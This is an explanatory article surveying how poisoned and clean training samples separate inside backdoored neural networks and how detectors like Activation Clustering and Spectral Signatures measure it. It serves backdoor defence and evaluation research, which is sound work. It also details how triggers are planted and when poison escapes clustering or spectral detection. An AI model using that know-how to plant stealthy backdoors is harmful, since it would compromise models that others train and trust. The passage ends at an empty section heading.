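# Measuring how far poisoned and clean samples separate inside a backdoored neural network

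## What is compared: poisoned and clean samples inside a backdoored network

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a neural network learns in training. It makes the network output a label chosen by an attacker whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the rule. An attacker can plant a backdoor just by putting altered examples in the data that someone else will use to train the network. Networks trained on such data often represent the altered examples differently from clean examples with the same label. Researchers call this difference separation, and they use it both to find the altered examples and to judge how well an attack is hidden. They measure it in several ways, which often give conflicting results.

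### A backdoor planted through the training data

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, with 50,000 training images divided evenly among ten classes. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) planted backdoors in networks trained on it. In one example, the attacker takes photographs of airplanes, turns one pixel near the bottom right of each grey, labels them as birds and adds them to the training set. The grey pixel is the trigger. Airplane is the source class, the image's true class, and bird is the target class, the label the attacker wants. Each altered, mislabelled photograph is a poisoned sample. The trained network still recognises ordinary airplanes, but it classifies most airplanes with the grey pixel as birds.

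The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the network assigns to the target class. In one pair of runs with bird as the target, 250 poisoned images produced a success rate of 74.2% and 500 produced 89.8%. A network trained only on clean data labels 1.2% of the same triggered images as birds, so hardly any of the effect comes from airplanes that look like birds. Accuracy on ordinary test images was about 92.3% in both runs, compared with 92.7% for the clean network.

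In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so the source class and the target class are the same. The comparison is still between images with and without the trigger that share a label.

### Representations, and why the comparison stays within one class

A representation is the vector of activations that a network produces for an input at a given layer. Most studies take it from the penultimate layer, whose output feeds a final linear classifier that turns the vector into one score per class. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used three common image networks whose representations have 64, 512 and 1,280 coordinates.

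The informative comparison is between clean and poisoned samples that share the target label. A large distance between samples with different labels doesn't indicate an attack, because any classifier has to separate birds from airplanes. A backdoored network labels both clean birds and poisoned airplanes as birds, but the two groups can still be far apart inside it, since a linear classifier gives the same label to all points on the same side of its boundaries.

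It is less clear why poisoned samples should separate from clean samples of the target class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, argued that the network recognises a clean sample by features of the target class, and a poisoned one by features of the source class together with the trigger. In their plots of a network trained on handwritten digits, poisoned samples lay close to clean samples of their source classes. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, attributed the label given to poisoned samples almost entirely to the trigger. They poisoned a traffic-sign dataset with 200 images from a single source class, 0.5% of the data. Adding the trigger then made the network assign the target label to 54.6% of images from all classes and 98.7% of images that belonged to no class. Chen and colleagues'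 explanation implies that poisoned samples should lie near their source class, while Tang and colleagues' implies that the trigger should determine their position. A measure of separation only requires them to lie apart from the clean target samples, which both explanations predict.

Training produces most of this separation. With 10% of the data poisoned, Chen and colleagues sorted the digit images under each label into two clusters. This distinguished poisoned from clean images with 58.6% accuracy when they clustered raw pixels and 99.97% when they clustered activations from the last hidden layer. Tran and colleagues likewise found that poisoned and clean photographs overlapped heavily as pixels but separated in the network's learned representations. They attribute this to training, which amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone predicts the label very well.

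The penultimate layer is the conventional choice, but not always the best one. Tran and colleagues reported results from a slightly earlier block of their network because their method removed the most poisoned images there. Plots in *FLARE* (2024) show that, for some attacks, poisoned and clean samples separate clearly at shallow and middle layers but less clearly at deep ones. A separation score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layer it came from.

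### A two-group model

A simple model lets us compare the measures on equal terms. Among samples with the target label, a fraction ε, called the class poison fraction, is poisoned. The clean samples have mean representation μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how much the representations spread in each direction. The poisoned samples have mean representation μ + Δ, where the vector Δ is the mean shift, and we assume for simplicity that they have the same covariance Σ.

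Someone who cannot tell the groups apart sees only the pooled data. Its mean is μ + εΔ. The clean group's own mean lies at −εΔ from that point and the poisoned group's at (1 − ε)Δ. Spread around a point other than a group's own mean equals the group's covariance plus the displacement multiplied by its own transpose, so the pooled covariance is

(1 − ε)(Σ + ε²ΔΔᵀ) + ε(Σ + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ) = Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

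Tran and colleagues derived the version for two groups with different covariances. The first term becomes the weighted average of those covariances, (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned, and the second term does not change.

The matrix ΔΔᵀ adds variance only along Δ, so when the two groups share Σ, poisoning stretches the class in that one direction. How much it stretches depends on the length of the shift and the number of poisoned samples. If 150 poisoned images join 5,000 clean ones, ε is about 0.029 and ε(1 − ε) is about 0.028. A shift of two clean standard deviations then raises the variance along Δ by only 11%, and doubling the variance takes a shift of about six standard deviations. Even a doubled variance may go unnoticed if the clean images vary far more in some other direction.

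The pooled mean moves by only εΔ, so it understates the size of the shift. When Tran and colleagues labelled airplanes as birds, the class mean, a vector of length 78.8, moved by 6.2. If that experiment used the 500 poisoned images shown in their plots, ε was 1/11 and Δ had a length of roughly 68, nearly as long as the class mean.

Real classes violate the model's assumptions to varying degrees. The poisoned group may be tighter or looser than the clean one, and poisoned samples from different source classes may form several clumps. In Tang and colleagues' plots, triggered images from two source classes overlapped but did not merge completely. Some detectors still assume something close to this model. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first subtracts the part of each representation that a set of clean images of the same class can reconstruct, then fits two groups with equal covariances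 and different means to the remainder.

### Evaluators and defenders

Researchers compute separation for two purposes. One is evaluation, where someone, typically studying an attack in the laboratory, measures how far apart the poisoned and clean samples lie. The evaluator has oracle labels, meaning they know which samples are poisoned because they planted the poison. Qi and colleagues used such labels to score attacks, and again to fit the flat boundary that best divides poisoned from clean samples. With that boundary, they still found a difference between the groups for attacks designed to reduce separation.

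A defender with a training set of doubtful origin has to work out whether a class contains both clean and poisoned samples. Yang and colleagues assume the defender does not know whether there is any poison, how much there is, what kind of attack produced it, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. They allow the defender a small set of trusted images, 30 per class by default, while Chen and colleagues assume none.

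Even with better calculations, a defender who splits a class into two groups still has to work out whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues split each class using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that returns two clusters here whether or not the class contains poison, so they needed a further test to decide whether the split indicated poisoning. Clean classes can also have real subgroups. Tran and colleagues tested such a case by merging cats and dogs into a class called pets. Poisoned cars labelled as pets still stood out, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one merged class and a fairly strong attack.

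Poisoned and clean samples can be far apart by an evaluator's measure without a defender being able to see it. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) plotted a CIFAR-10 class containing 250 poisoned images along the two directions in which the pooled data varied most. The poisoned images were indistinguishable from the clean ones. The two groups were clearly separated in the plane that best separates them, but finding that plane requires knowledge of the poisoned samples. The clean images varied little in that plane, so a defender could not find it from the overall spread of the data.

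The five measures differ in which of these questions they can address and in what they require.

| Measure | Evaluator: how far apart are the known groups? | Defender: are there two groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score (distance to a point's own group against distance to the other group) | Takes the groups from oracle labels | Takes the groups from a clustering algorithm, then needs a threshold |
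| Cluster sizes | Not a distance; oracle labels can only check the split | Needs a clustering algorithm and an upper limit on the poisoned share |
| Spectral outlier score (squared projection on the top singular direction, where the class varies most) | Oracle labels grade the ranking afterwards | Needs no poison labels, but a cut-off requires a guess at the number of poisoned samples |
| Mahalanobis distance (distance in units of the data's own spread) | Takes both means and the covariance from labelled groups | Needs an estimate of the clean mean and covariance |
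| Linear probe (a linear classifier trained to tell poisoned from clean) | Needs oracle labels for training | Unavailable without known poisoned samples |

Some results mix the two columns. Researchers often compute a defender's score without labels and then use oracle labels to grade it, for instance by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 is chance). Other experiments give the defender some of the oracle's information. Yang and colleagues ran Hayase and colleagues' detector with the target class and the number of poisoned samples supplied, a setup they called semi-oracle. A good result there shows that the detector can pick out poisoned samples once the target class is known, but not whether it could have found that class itself.

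### Poison rate and class poison fraction

Studies also describe the amount of poison in incompatible ways. The poison rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the whole training set. The class poison fraction ε is the same number divided by the number of samples that carry the target label. Qi and colleagues used 150 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 by default. That is a poison rate of 0.3%, but the target class holds 5,000 clean images and 150 poisoned ones, so ε is 2.9%. The pooled covariance and every measure computed within the class depend on ε.

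Hayase and colleagues divide the number of poisoned images by the number of clean samples in the target class, so the same 150 images count as 3.0%. Tran and colleagues calculate their "5%" of a label the same way, from 250 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, though the poisoned images make up 4.8% of the enlarged class. The difference is trivial at these levels but grows with the number of poisoned images. Adding 2,500 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones gives 50% by Hayase and colleagues' definition, but 33% of the enlarged class.

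The gap between poison rate and ε depends mostly on the number of classes. Suppose a dataset has K equal-sized classes, and the attacker relabels images from outside the target class without changing the total number of images. A poison rate ρ then gives ε = ρK / (1 + ρK). The table applies this formula to CIFAR-10 and two datasets with more classes, and shows the factor ε(1 − ε) from the pooled covariance in brackets.

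| Dataset | Classes | ε at a 0.3% poison rate | ε at a 5% poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.9% (0.03) | 33% (0.22) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 23% (0.18) | 83% (0.14) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 38% (0.23) | 91% (0.08) |

At a 5% poison rate on CIFAR-100, clean images are the minority in their own class, so a defender who treats the smaller cluster as suspicious would throw out the wrong images. Chen and colleagues rule this out by explicitly assuming that the attacker cannot poison more than half of a class.

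Clean-label attacks alter only images that already have the target label, so the target class does not grow and ε is ρK. The poison rate cannot exceed that class's share of the training set, which is 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), a measurement study of ten attacks, therefore used clean-label rates of 0.7% and 0.4% on those datasets, which amount to 70% and 80% of the target class. It used 5% for most other attacks.

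## Silhouette scores and cluster sizes

The silhouette score measures how well a set of points fits a given division into groups. For each point, let a be its mean distance to the other points in its own group, and b its mean distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A point's silhouette score approaches 1 when the point is much nearer to its own group than to the other group. It is 0 when both groups are equally far away and negative when the other group is nearer. The score of the whole division is the average over all points.

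Suppose a network represents each sample as a single number, with three clean samples at 0, 1 and 2 and two poisoned samples at 6 and 7. The clean sample at 2 is on average 1.5 from the rest of its group (a) and 4.5 from the other group (b), so its silhouette s, defined as (b − a) / max(a, b), is 0.67. For the poisoned sample at 7, a is 1 and b is 6, so s is 0.83. The average silhouette over all five samples is 0.78. If the poisoned sample at 6 moves to 1, in the middle of the clean group, its silhouette drops to −0.89 and the average drops to 0.18.

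Real representations have many coordinates, and this matters a great deal for the score. In the two-group model, let T be the total variance of a group, summed over all directions. With many directions, the distance between two samples of the same group is close to √(2T), and between samples of different groups it is close to √(2T + ‖Δ‖²). Almost every point then has a silhouette of about

s ≈ 1 − 1/√(1 + ‖Δ‖²/(2T)).

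The class poison fraction ε does not appear in this formula, so if the groups are known and equally spread out, the score doesn't depend directly on how many samples are poisoned. It does depend on variance in every direction, including directions unrelated to the trigger. A shift of six standard deviations gives a silhouette of about 0.40 with ten directions of equal variance but only 0.02 with 512, even though a flat boundary halfway between the groups would misplace only about one sample in 700.

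The average score can also mislead when one group is much tighter than the other. Suppose 2.9% of a class is poisoned, the poisoned group has a tenth of the clean group's total variance, and ‖Δ‖² is half the clean total. Clean samples are then closer, on average, to the poisoned group than to each other, and score about −0.11. The poisoned samples score 0.65, but they are so few that the overall average is −0.08. Yet with variance spread equally over 512 directions, the two groups' centres would be 16 clean standard deviations apart. Averaging the clean and poisoned scores separately would reveal the difference.

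### Known groups and fitted groups

Papers use the silhouette score for two purposes and often don't distinguish them. An evaluator who knows which samples are poisoned uses it to measure how far apart the poisoned and clean groups lie. A defender has to get the groups from a clustering algorithm, so the score only measures how well the data split into two groups, whatever those groups are.

Tajalli and colleagues group samples by oracle labels and score the groups on a two-dimensional t-SNE map, which places similar samples near each other but does not preserve distances. On CIFAR-10, a simple patch trigger (the BadNets attack) scored 0.507 at a 5% poison rate and 0.355 at 0.3%. Adap-Patch, an attack designed to reduce separation, scored 0.050 at 0.3% with an attack success rate of 92.2%. They retrained Adap-Patch 14 times, and its silhouette stayed between 0.02 and 0.20. The lowest score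 among 28 models with four other attacks was 0.37. The 28 models had a 5% poison rate, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but at 0.3% a blended-image trigger still scored 0.276. The measure is fairly repeatable, typically varying by about 3% across training seeds for the four comparison attacks.

A positive score doesn't show that there are two populations when a clustering algorithm chose the groups, because the algorithm chooses them to be compact. For example, k-means can split points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 into {0, 1} and {2, 3, 4}, and the average silhouette is 0.47 even though the points are evenly spaced. A defender therefore needs to know what score a clean class would get.

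The clustering algorithm also matters. *FL-PBM* (2026), a defence for networks that several parties train together, first projects each class onto its directions of greatest variance. It then fits a mixture of two Gaussian distributions and treats the larger component as benign. The silhouette, computed from the fitted assignments, measures only the quality of the split. Each component has its own weight and covariance, so the mixture can represent a small, tight group next to a large, loose one more easily than k-means can.

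Either a high or a low silhouette score can indicate poison, depending on which samples are scored. Most detectors based on k-means treat a high score as evidence of poison, because a high score for a whole class means that the class splits neatly in two. *QSentry* (2025), a detector for quantum neural networks, gives separate scores for clean and backdoor samples. The clean samples have high silhouettes and the backdoor samples have lower ones, in some settings between 0.36 and 0.45. A low score there means that the backdoor samples are scattered or close to another group.

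In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) mix up the two uses of the silhouette score. They planted a backdoor in a network that detects malicious internet traffic, then clustered the activations of traffic that the network had classified as benign. The silhouette was 0.62 for two clusters and 0.73 for three, and they took the peak at three as evidence that there were no two clear groups. But 0.62 is several times higher than the thresholds that defenders normally use to flag a class. The peak at three is also weak evidence against poisoning, since a class with two natural subgroups and one poisoned group would also produce it. Their better evidence was that malicious traffic with the trigger appeared in both clusters when k-means split the activations in two, which they could check only because they knew which samples had the trigger.

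### Activation Clustering

The best-known method based on fitted groups is Activation Clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues. It works as follows.

1. The defender trains the network on the untrusted data.
2. They run every training sample through the trained network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. They sort these vectors by label and analyse each class separately.
4. They reduce each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for linear combinations of the activations that are as statistically independent as possible.
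5. They split the class into two clusters using k-means.

Chen and colleagues found that independent component analysis worked better than principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Six or fourteen components gave about the same results as ten. They also tried three other clustering algorithms and chose k-means for its speed and accuracy.

The defender then has to decide whether the smaller cluster is poisoned, and Chen and colleagues proposed three tests. One compares the sizes of the clusters. If an attacker can poison at most some known share of a class, a cluster below that share is suspect. Another flags a class whose silhouette score exceeds a threshold. They recommended estimating the threshold from trusted clean data, or otherwise choosing a value between 0.10 and 0.15.

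In the third test, the defender removes the suspect cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed samples. The new network should give most of them their original label if the cluster was clean, or the label of their source class if it was poisoned. The defender divides the number of samples that receive their original label by the number that receive the most common other label, and treats a result below 1 as a sign of poison.

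The table shows the first two tests on some of Chen and colleagues' classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version.

| Class | Poisoned share | Smaller cluster: clean / poisoned version | Silhouette: clean / poisoned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% / 15% | 0.11 / 0.33 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% / 15% | 0.08 / 0.10 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% / 15% | 0.09 / 0.22 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% | 37% / 15% | 0.11 / 0.13 |
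| Warning signs | 30% | 45% / 29% | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Negative film reviews | 10% | 44% / 9% | 0.07 / 0.30 |

In every poisoned class, the smaller cluster's share of the samples was close to the true poisoned share. But the clean digit 4 split 30/70, almost the same as the poisoned warning signs, so cluster size alone could not distinguish the two. The silhouette score was less reliable. Across all ten classes tested, a threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the poisoned versions without flagging any clean one. The warning signs had the same silhouette score with and without poison.

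The retraining test did best, with a ratio of at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones, both far from the cut-off. But it takes a lot of computation. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that checking both clusters in each of K classes requires training 2K new networks. The test would probably also miss clean-label attacks, since a network trained without the poisoned images would still correctly assign them to the target class.

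### When k-means finds the poisoned group

K-means searches for the split that minimises the mean squared distance from each sample to the centre of its cluster. Dividing a class into two clusters that hold shares p and 1 − p of its samples, with centres a distance v apart, reduces the mean squared distance by p(1 − p)v².

One way to split the samples is to separate the poisoned ones from the clean ones. This reduces the error by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², where ε is the share of samples that are poisoned and ‖Δ‖ is the distance between the centres of the two groups.

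The other ignores the poison and cuts the clean cloud in half. If the cloud is Gaussian, the best place to halve it is across its widest direction, where the variance is λ₁. The mean of each half lies √(2λ₁/π) from the middle, so the centres are 2√(2λ₁/π) apart. With p equal to ½, the error falls by

¼ × 4 × 2λ₁/π = (2/π)λ₁,

or about 64% of the variance in that direction. Separating the poison is the better of the two splits only if

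ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > (2/π)λ₁.

The next table gives the shift this requires, in units of the clean standard deviation along the widest direction.

| Class poison fraction ε | Minimum shift |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.0 |
| 2.9% | 4.7 |
| 10% | 2.7 |
| 15% | 2.2 |
| 33% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.6 |

A few poisoned samples contribute little to the total error, so k-means doesn't separate them unless they lie very far from the clean ones. When 2.9% of the samples are poisoned (150 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 class), the shift has to be almost twice as large as at 10%.

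For k-means, the size of the shift has to be measured against the spread in the widest direction, even if the shift points in a different direction. Suppose the clean samples' standard deviation is three times as large in their widest direction as it is along Δ. A shift of six standard deviations along Δ is enough for a nearly perfect boundary, but it equals only two standard deviations in the widest direction, so k-means will split the clean samples in half unless about a fifth of the class is poisoned. Chen and colleagues applied k-means after ICA, so the relevant spread in their method is that of the ten components, not the raw activations.

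The condition compares only two splits, and real classes can be harder to separate. If the shift lies along the widest direction, a cut near the middle of the clean cloud also captures part of the distance to the poisoned group. At 2.9%, this raises the required shift to nearly six standard deviations. If the clean class consists of two real subgroups, separating them can remove nearly all the variance in that direction instead of 64%, which raises the required shift by up to a quarter. Where the table gives shifts below about two standard deviations, the groups overlap so much that k-means will put many samples in the wrong cluster even when it cuts in roughly the right direction.

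The cluster-size test works only if the poisoned share of a class, ε, is large enough for k-means to find the poison but small enough for the smaller cluster to look unusual. If k-means separates the poison, the smaller cluster holds a share ε of the class. If it instead splits the clean samples in half, the clusters are about equal and the class looks clean. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the released code for Activation Clustering treats a cluster as poisoned if it holds less than 35% of its class. For a shift of four standard deviations, the test therefore works when ε is between roughly 4% and 35%. The same cut-off would have flagged two of Chen and colleagues' ten clean classes, both of which split 30/70.

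*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports one result inside such a range and one outside it. In a set of chest X-rays, 471 of the 1,685 images in the target class (28%) were poisoned. Over five training runs, the cluster-size test flagged between 466 and 471 of them and no clean images. On CIFAR-10 with a 10% poison rate, half the target class was poisoned and the test flagged nothing. K-means may still have separated the two groups, since an even mixture is the easiest case in the table, but the size rule discards any split that is close to equal. The study did not check whether k-means had separated them. An attacker can exploit the size rule by adding more poisoned images.

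The test can also raise false alarms. In the same study, two of five otherwise identical training runs on entirely clean data produced a flagged cluster. Near-duplicate images or natural subclasses might explain these clusters, but the study did not establish the cause.

A small cluster does not necessarily consist of poisoned samples. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) therefore used two measurements on networks that process computer code. It compared the size of the smaller cluster with the poison rate, then used oracle labels to count how many of that cluster's samples were actually poisoned. The count is more informative because a cluster can have the expected size by chance. Activation Clustering failed to separate poisoned from clean examples for all three attacks in the study.

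### Why clean and infected classes get similar silhouettes

A silhouette threshold works only if infected classes score higher than clean ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *PiDAn* that infected and clean classes both scored between 0.08 and 0.14. They tested three attacks on 20 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on a set of German traffic signs. Each ImageNet class had 800 genuine images, and they added 400 poisoned ones to the target class, so ε was 33%. The table shows how many classes the threshold flagged for BadNets, the simplest of the three attacks.

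| Threshold | ImageNet: infected / clean classes flagged | Traffic signs: infected / clean classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 51.0% / 38.4% | 100% / 59.5% |
| 0.12 | 8.0% / 19.5% | 66.7% / 32.4% |
| 0.15 | 3.0% / 2.6% | 3.3% / 18.8% |

No threshold in the recommended range works on ImageNet or the traffic signs. The test flagged a larger share of the clean classes than of the infected ones at 0.12 on ImageNet and at 0.15 on the traffic signs. Wang and colleagues were comparing Activation Clustering with their own detector, so they had little reason to tune Activation Clustering. But Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in malware classifiers, where silhouette scores stayed around 0.10 to 0.15 whether or not the network was poisoned.

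The clusters were much more accurate than these scores suggest. When Wang and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew which ImageNet class was infected, k-means found 80.3% of the BadNets samples and wrongly included 7.4% of the genuine ones, yet the silhouette score for that split looked ordinary.

The silhouette formula suggests a reason. Standard ICA software usually gives all ten components the same variance, which we can set to 1. The between-group part of the variance along the shift, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², then cannot exceed 1, so ‖Δ‖² cannot exceed 1/(ε(1 − ε)). When ε is one third, that limit is 4.5. The other nine components contribute a total variance of 9 within each group, so the formula gives a silhouette of at most about 0.11, however well the network separates the groups. Splitting a clean Gaussian cloud with ten such components in half gives about 0.06. A perfectly separated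 class therefore scores only about 0.05 higher than a clean one, and small irregularities in a clean class can raise its score by that much.

Under the same assumptions, the maximum rises to about 0.17 when 15% of the class is poisoned and 0.23 when 9% is. This may explain why the film reviews in Chen and colleagues' experiments scored far higher than the warning signs, which contained three times as much poison. But several of their digit classes scored above 0.17, and one scored 0.33, so real activations are not Gaussian enough for the limit to hold exactly.

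The typical score of a clean class also varies between networks. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* trained six wide residual networks, a common type of image classifier, on clean data. The highest silhouette among the ten classes ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, compared with 0.11 for Chen and colleagues' clean digit classifiers. A threshold of 0.15 would have raised a false alarm on all six. A defender with trusted clean data could set a higher threshold for such a network, as Chen and colleagues recommend, but a higher threshold would not help where clean and infected classes score alike.

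In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet networks trained on clean data for patterns that happen to act as triggers. They then compared the silhouette scores of sets of clean images with those of sets that also contained images with such a trigger. The scores were thoroughly mixed, and many of the highest belonged to the clean sets. Tao and colleagues explain that these triggers exploit features the network learned from normal data, so there is less reason to expect separation than with a planted backdoor. The clean sets' high scores also matter for planted backdoors, because they show that ordinary images can form two neat clusters without any trigger.

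### Poisoned samples that split by source class

In many attacks, the poisoned samples come from every class except the target and can form several clumps instead of the single group described so far. This affects the silhouette even when an evaluator has oracle labels.

Suppose the clean samples lie at −1, 0 and 1, and two poisoned samples lie at 7 and 8. If two more poisoned samples also lie at 7 and 8, the average silhouette is 0.87. If they lie at −7 and −8 instead, it falls to 0.20. The poisoned samples are still as far from the clean group as before, but each is now far from half of its own group, which increases a and makes all four of their silhouettes negative. Comparing means does even worse, because the two poisoned clumps average to zero, as the clean samples do, so the mean shift Δ is zero.

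Tajalli and colleagues proposed the Class-Specific Davies–Bouldin Index (CDBI) for such cases. It adapts an older clustering measure, the Davies–Bouldin index, which divides the spread of two groups by the distance between their centres. Let B be the clean samples of the target class and P_c the poisoned samples from source class c. S(A) is the mean distance from the samples in a group A to their centre, and M(B, P_c) is the distance between the two centres. For each source class,

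DBI_c = (S(B) + S(P_c)) / M(B, P_c),

and CDBI is the average of DBI_c over all source classes. A low value means that the poisoned clumps lie far from the clean samples relative to their spread, so CDBI runs in the opposite direction to the silhouette. In the example, each clump has a spread of 0.5, the clean group has a spread of 0.67 and the centres are 7.5 apart. CDBI is 0.16, exactly what it would be if all the poisoned samples were on one side.

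WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, shows how the silhouette score and CDBI can disagree. In Tajalli and colleagues' map of the CIFAR-10 network, its poisoned samples form subgroups by source class. Among the seven attacks in their main CIFAR-10 comparison with a 5% poison rate and a success rate above 90%, WaNet had the lowest silhouette score, 0.382, so it appeared to be the best hidden. But its CDBI of 0.641 was the third lowest, which places it among the most clearly separated. BadNets was well separated on both measures, with a silhouette score of 0.507 and a CDBI of 0.574. The distances between WaNet's own subgroups apparently lowered its silhouette score, which made the attack look well hidden.

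The exact ranks deserve less weight than this contrast. Another attack had a CDBI of 0.640, and when Tajalli and colleagues retrained four of the attacks with different seeds, the order by CDBI changed more than the order by silhouette. WaNet's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% across seeds. CDBI values also depend on the t-SNE map, so they are comparable only within one stated embedding.

Fragmentation does not occur in every attack with several source classes. When Chen and colleagues poisoned one digit class with images from three others, k-means still separated poisoned from clean images with more than 99.9% accuracy. The silhouette and CDBI agree for most attacks. Their rank correlation was about 0.89 across all of Tajalli and colleagues' configurations, or 0.78 within a single dataset.

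A single source class can dominate CDBI, because the distance between centres is in the denominator of each DBI. If the centre of one source class nearly coincides with that of the clean samples, its DBI becomes very large and raises the average. For example, when eight source classes have a DBI of 0.5 and a ninth has a DBI of 20, CDBI is 2.7, which suggests heavy overlap even though eight of the nine groups are well separated. The individual DBI values would show this. For clean-label attacks, which have a single source class, CDBI reduces to the ordinary index for two groups.

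## Outlier scores along the top singular directions

Spectral Signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, scores each sample using the single direction in which the class varies most, whereas k-means sorts the class into two groups. If the poisoned samples lie far enough from the clean ones, the gap between them accounts for the largest variation in the class, so this direction points roughly along the mean shift Δ.

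1. The defender trains the network on the untrusted data and records the representation R(x) of every training sample x.
2. For each class, they subtract the class mean R̂ from every representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
3. They compute the top right singular vector v of this matrix, which is the unit vector along which the rows vary most. It is also the top eigenvector of the class covariance.
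4. They give each sample the outlier score τ = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)², its squared projection on v.
5. They remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as they think could be poisoned, and train a new network on the rest.

Squaring is necessary because v and −v are equally valid singular vectors, so the defender cannot know which side the poisoned samples are on. But squaring can also give a clean sample a higher score than a poisoned one. In the silhouette example, the clean samples are at 0, 1 and 2 and the poisoned ones are at 6 and 7. The poisoned samples pull the mean up to 3.2, so the clean sample at 0 scores 10.2 while the poisoned sample at 6 scores only 7.8. This matters little when only a few percent of a class is poisoned.

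The method ranks samples but does not test whether a class contains poison. A defender who suspects 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and doesn't know the target class would remove 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) point out that Tran and colleagues' evaluation assumed the defender knew the target class.

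### When the top direction is guaranteed to work

Tran and colleagues call two groups ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t on the distance from the pooled mean, measured along v, meets two conditions:

- less than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie further out than t;
- less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples lie closer in than t.

They then give a condition under which this holds. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and let ε be below one half. The groups are ε-spectrally separable if

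‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The proof first shows that v has to point roughly along Δ. The pooled variance along Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², and v has at least as much variance as any other direction. But the variance along v is at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v · Δ)². Combining the two gives

(v · Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)) ≥ ⅔‖Δ‖²,

so the angle between v and Δ is at most about 35 degrees, and the two group means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v. (The paper states a weaker bound, but its own steps give this one.)

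The second part uses Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution, at most a fraction σ²/s² of a group lies further than s from its mean, so at most a fraction ε lies further than σ/√ε. When ε is small, the pooled mean is close to the clean mean, and a threshold about halfway between the groups satisfies both conditions.

The required shift is about 14σ with 150 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 class (ε = 2.9%) and about 8σ with 500 (ε = 9%), where σ is the standard deviation in the widest direction. But this condition is sufficient, not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality allows for much heavier tails than most data have, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constants. If both groups are Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, shifts of about 4.2σ and 3.4σ, respectively, are enough. A shift of 6σ therefore doesn't show that the poison is hidden from this method.

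A class can meet the definition of separability and still keep much of its poison after the highest-scoring samples are removed. Tran and colleagues write that removing the top ε of a separable class is "essentially guaranteed" to remove all the poison, but at ε = 2.9% the definition allows about 145 of the 5,000 clean images to lie beyond the threshold. If all of them outscored the poisoned images, removing the top 225 samples would leave 70 of the 150 poisoned ones. Removal would work much better on well-behaved data, but that depends on the tails of the distribution, which the definition barely restricts.

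### Evidence from the singular values

Tran and colleagues computed the three largest singular values for two classes, first with only the clean images and then with the poisoned images included.

| Class | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, clean only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned airplanes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats, clean only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

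The top value rose by 35% for birds and 85% for cats. The second and third values after poisoning are close to the first and second values before it. The two-group model predicts this when the poison adds one strong new direction and leaves the old ones almost unchanged.

These figures also show how conservative the 6σ²/ε condition is. Squaring a singular value and dividing by the number of samples gives the variance in that direction, so the clean bird images have a standard deviation of about 17 in their widest direction. Assuming 500 poisoned images, the mean shift was roughly 68, or about 4σ. The same calculation gives 5.6σ for cats. Both shifts are well below the required 8σ, yet in Tran and colleagues' ResNet runs with 500 poisoned images, the method never left more than seven of those images in the training set.

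Simpler scores did worse on the same data. The lengths of the representation vectors differed somewhat between poisoned and clean images but overlapped substantially, because length combines variation from every direction, and most of that variation is unrelated to the trigger. Projecting onto a random direction didn't separate the groups either, because in d dimensions a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the squared shift between them.

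### When the top direction misses the poison

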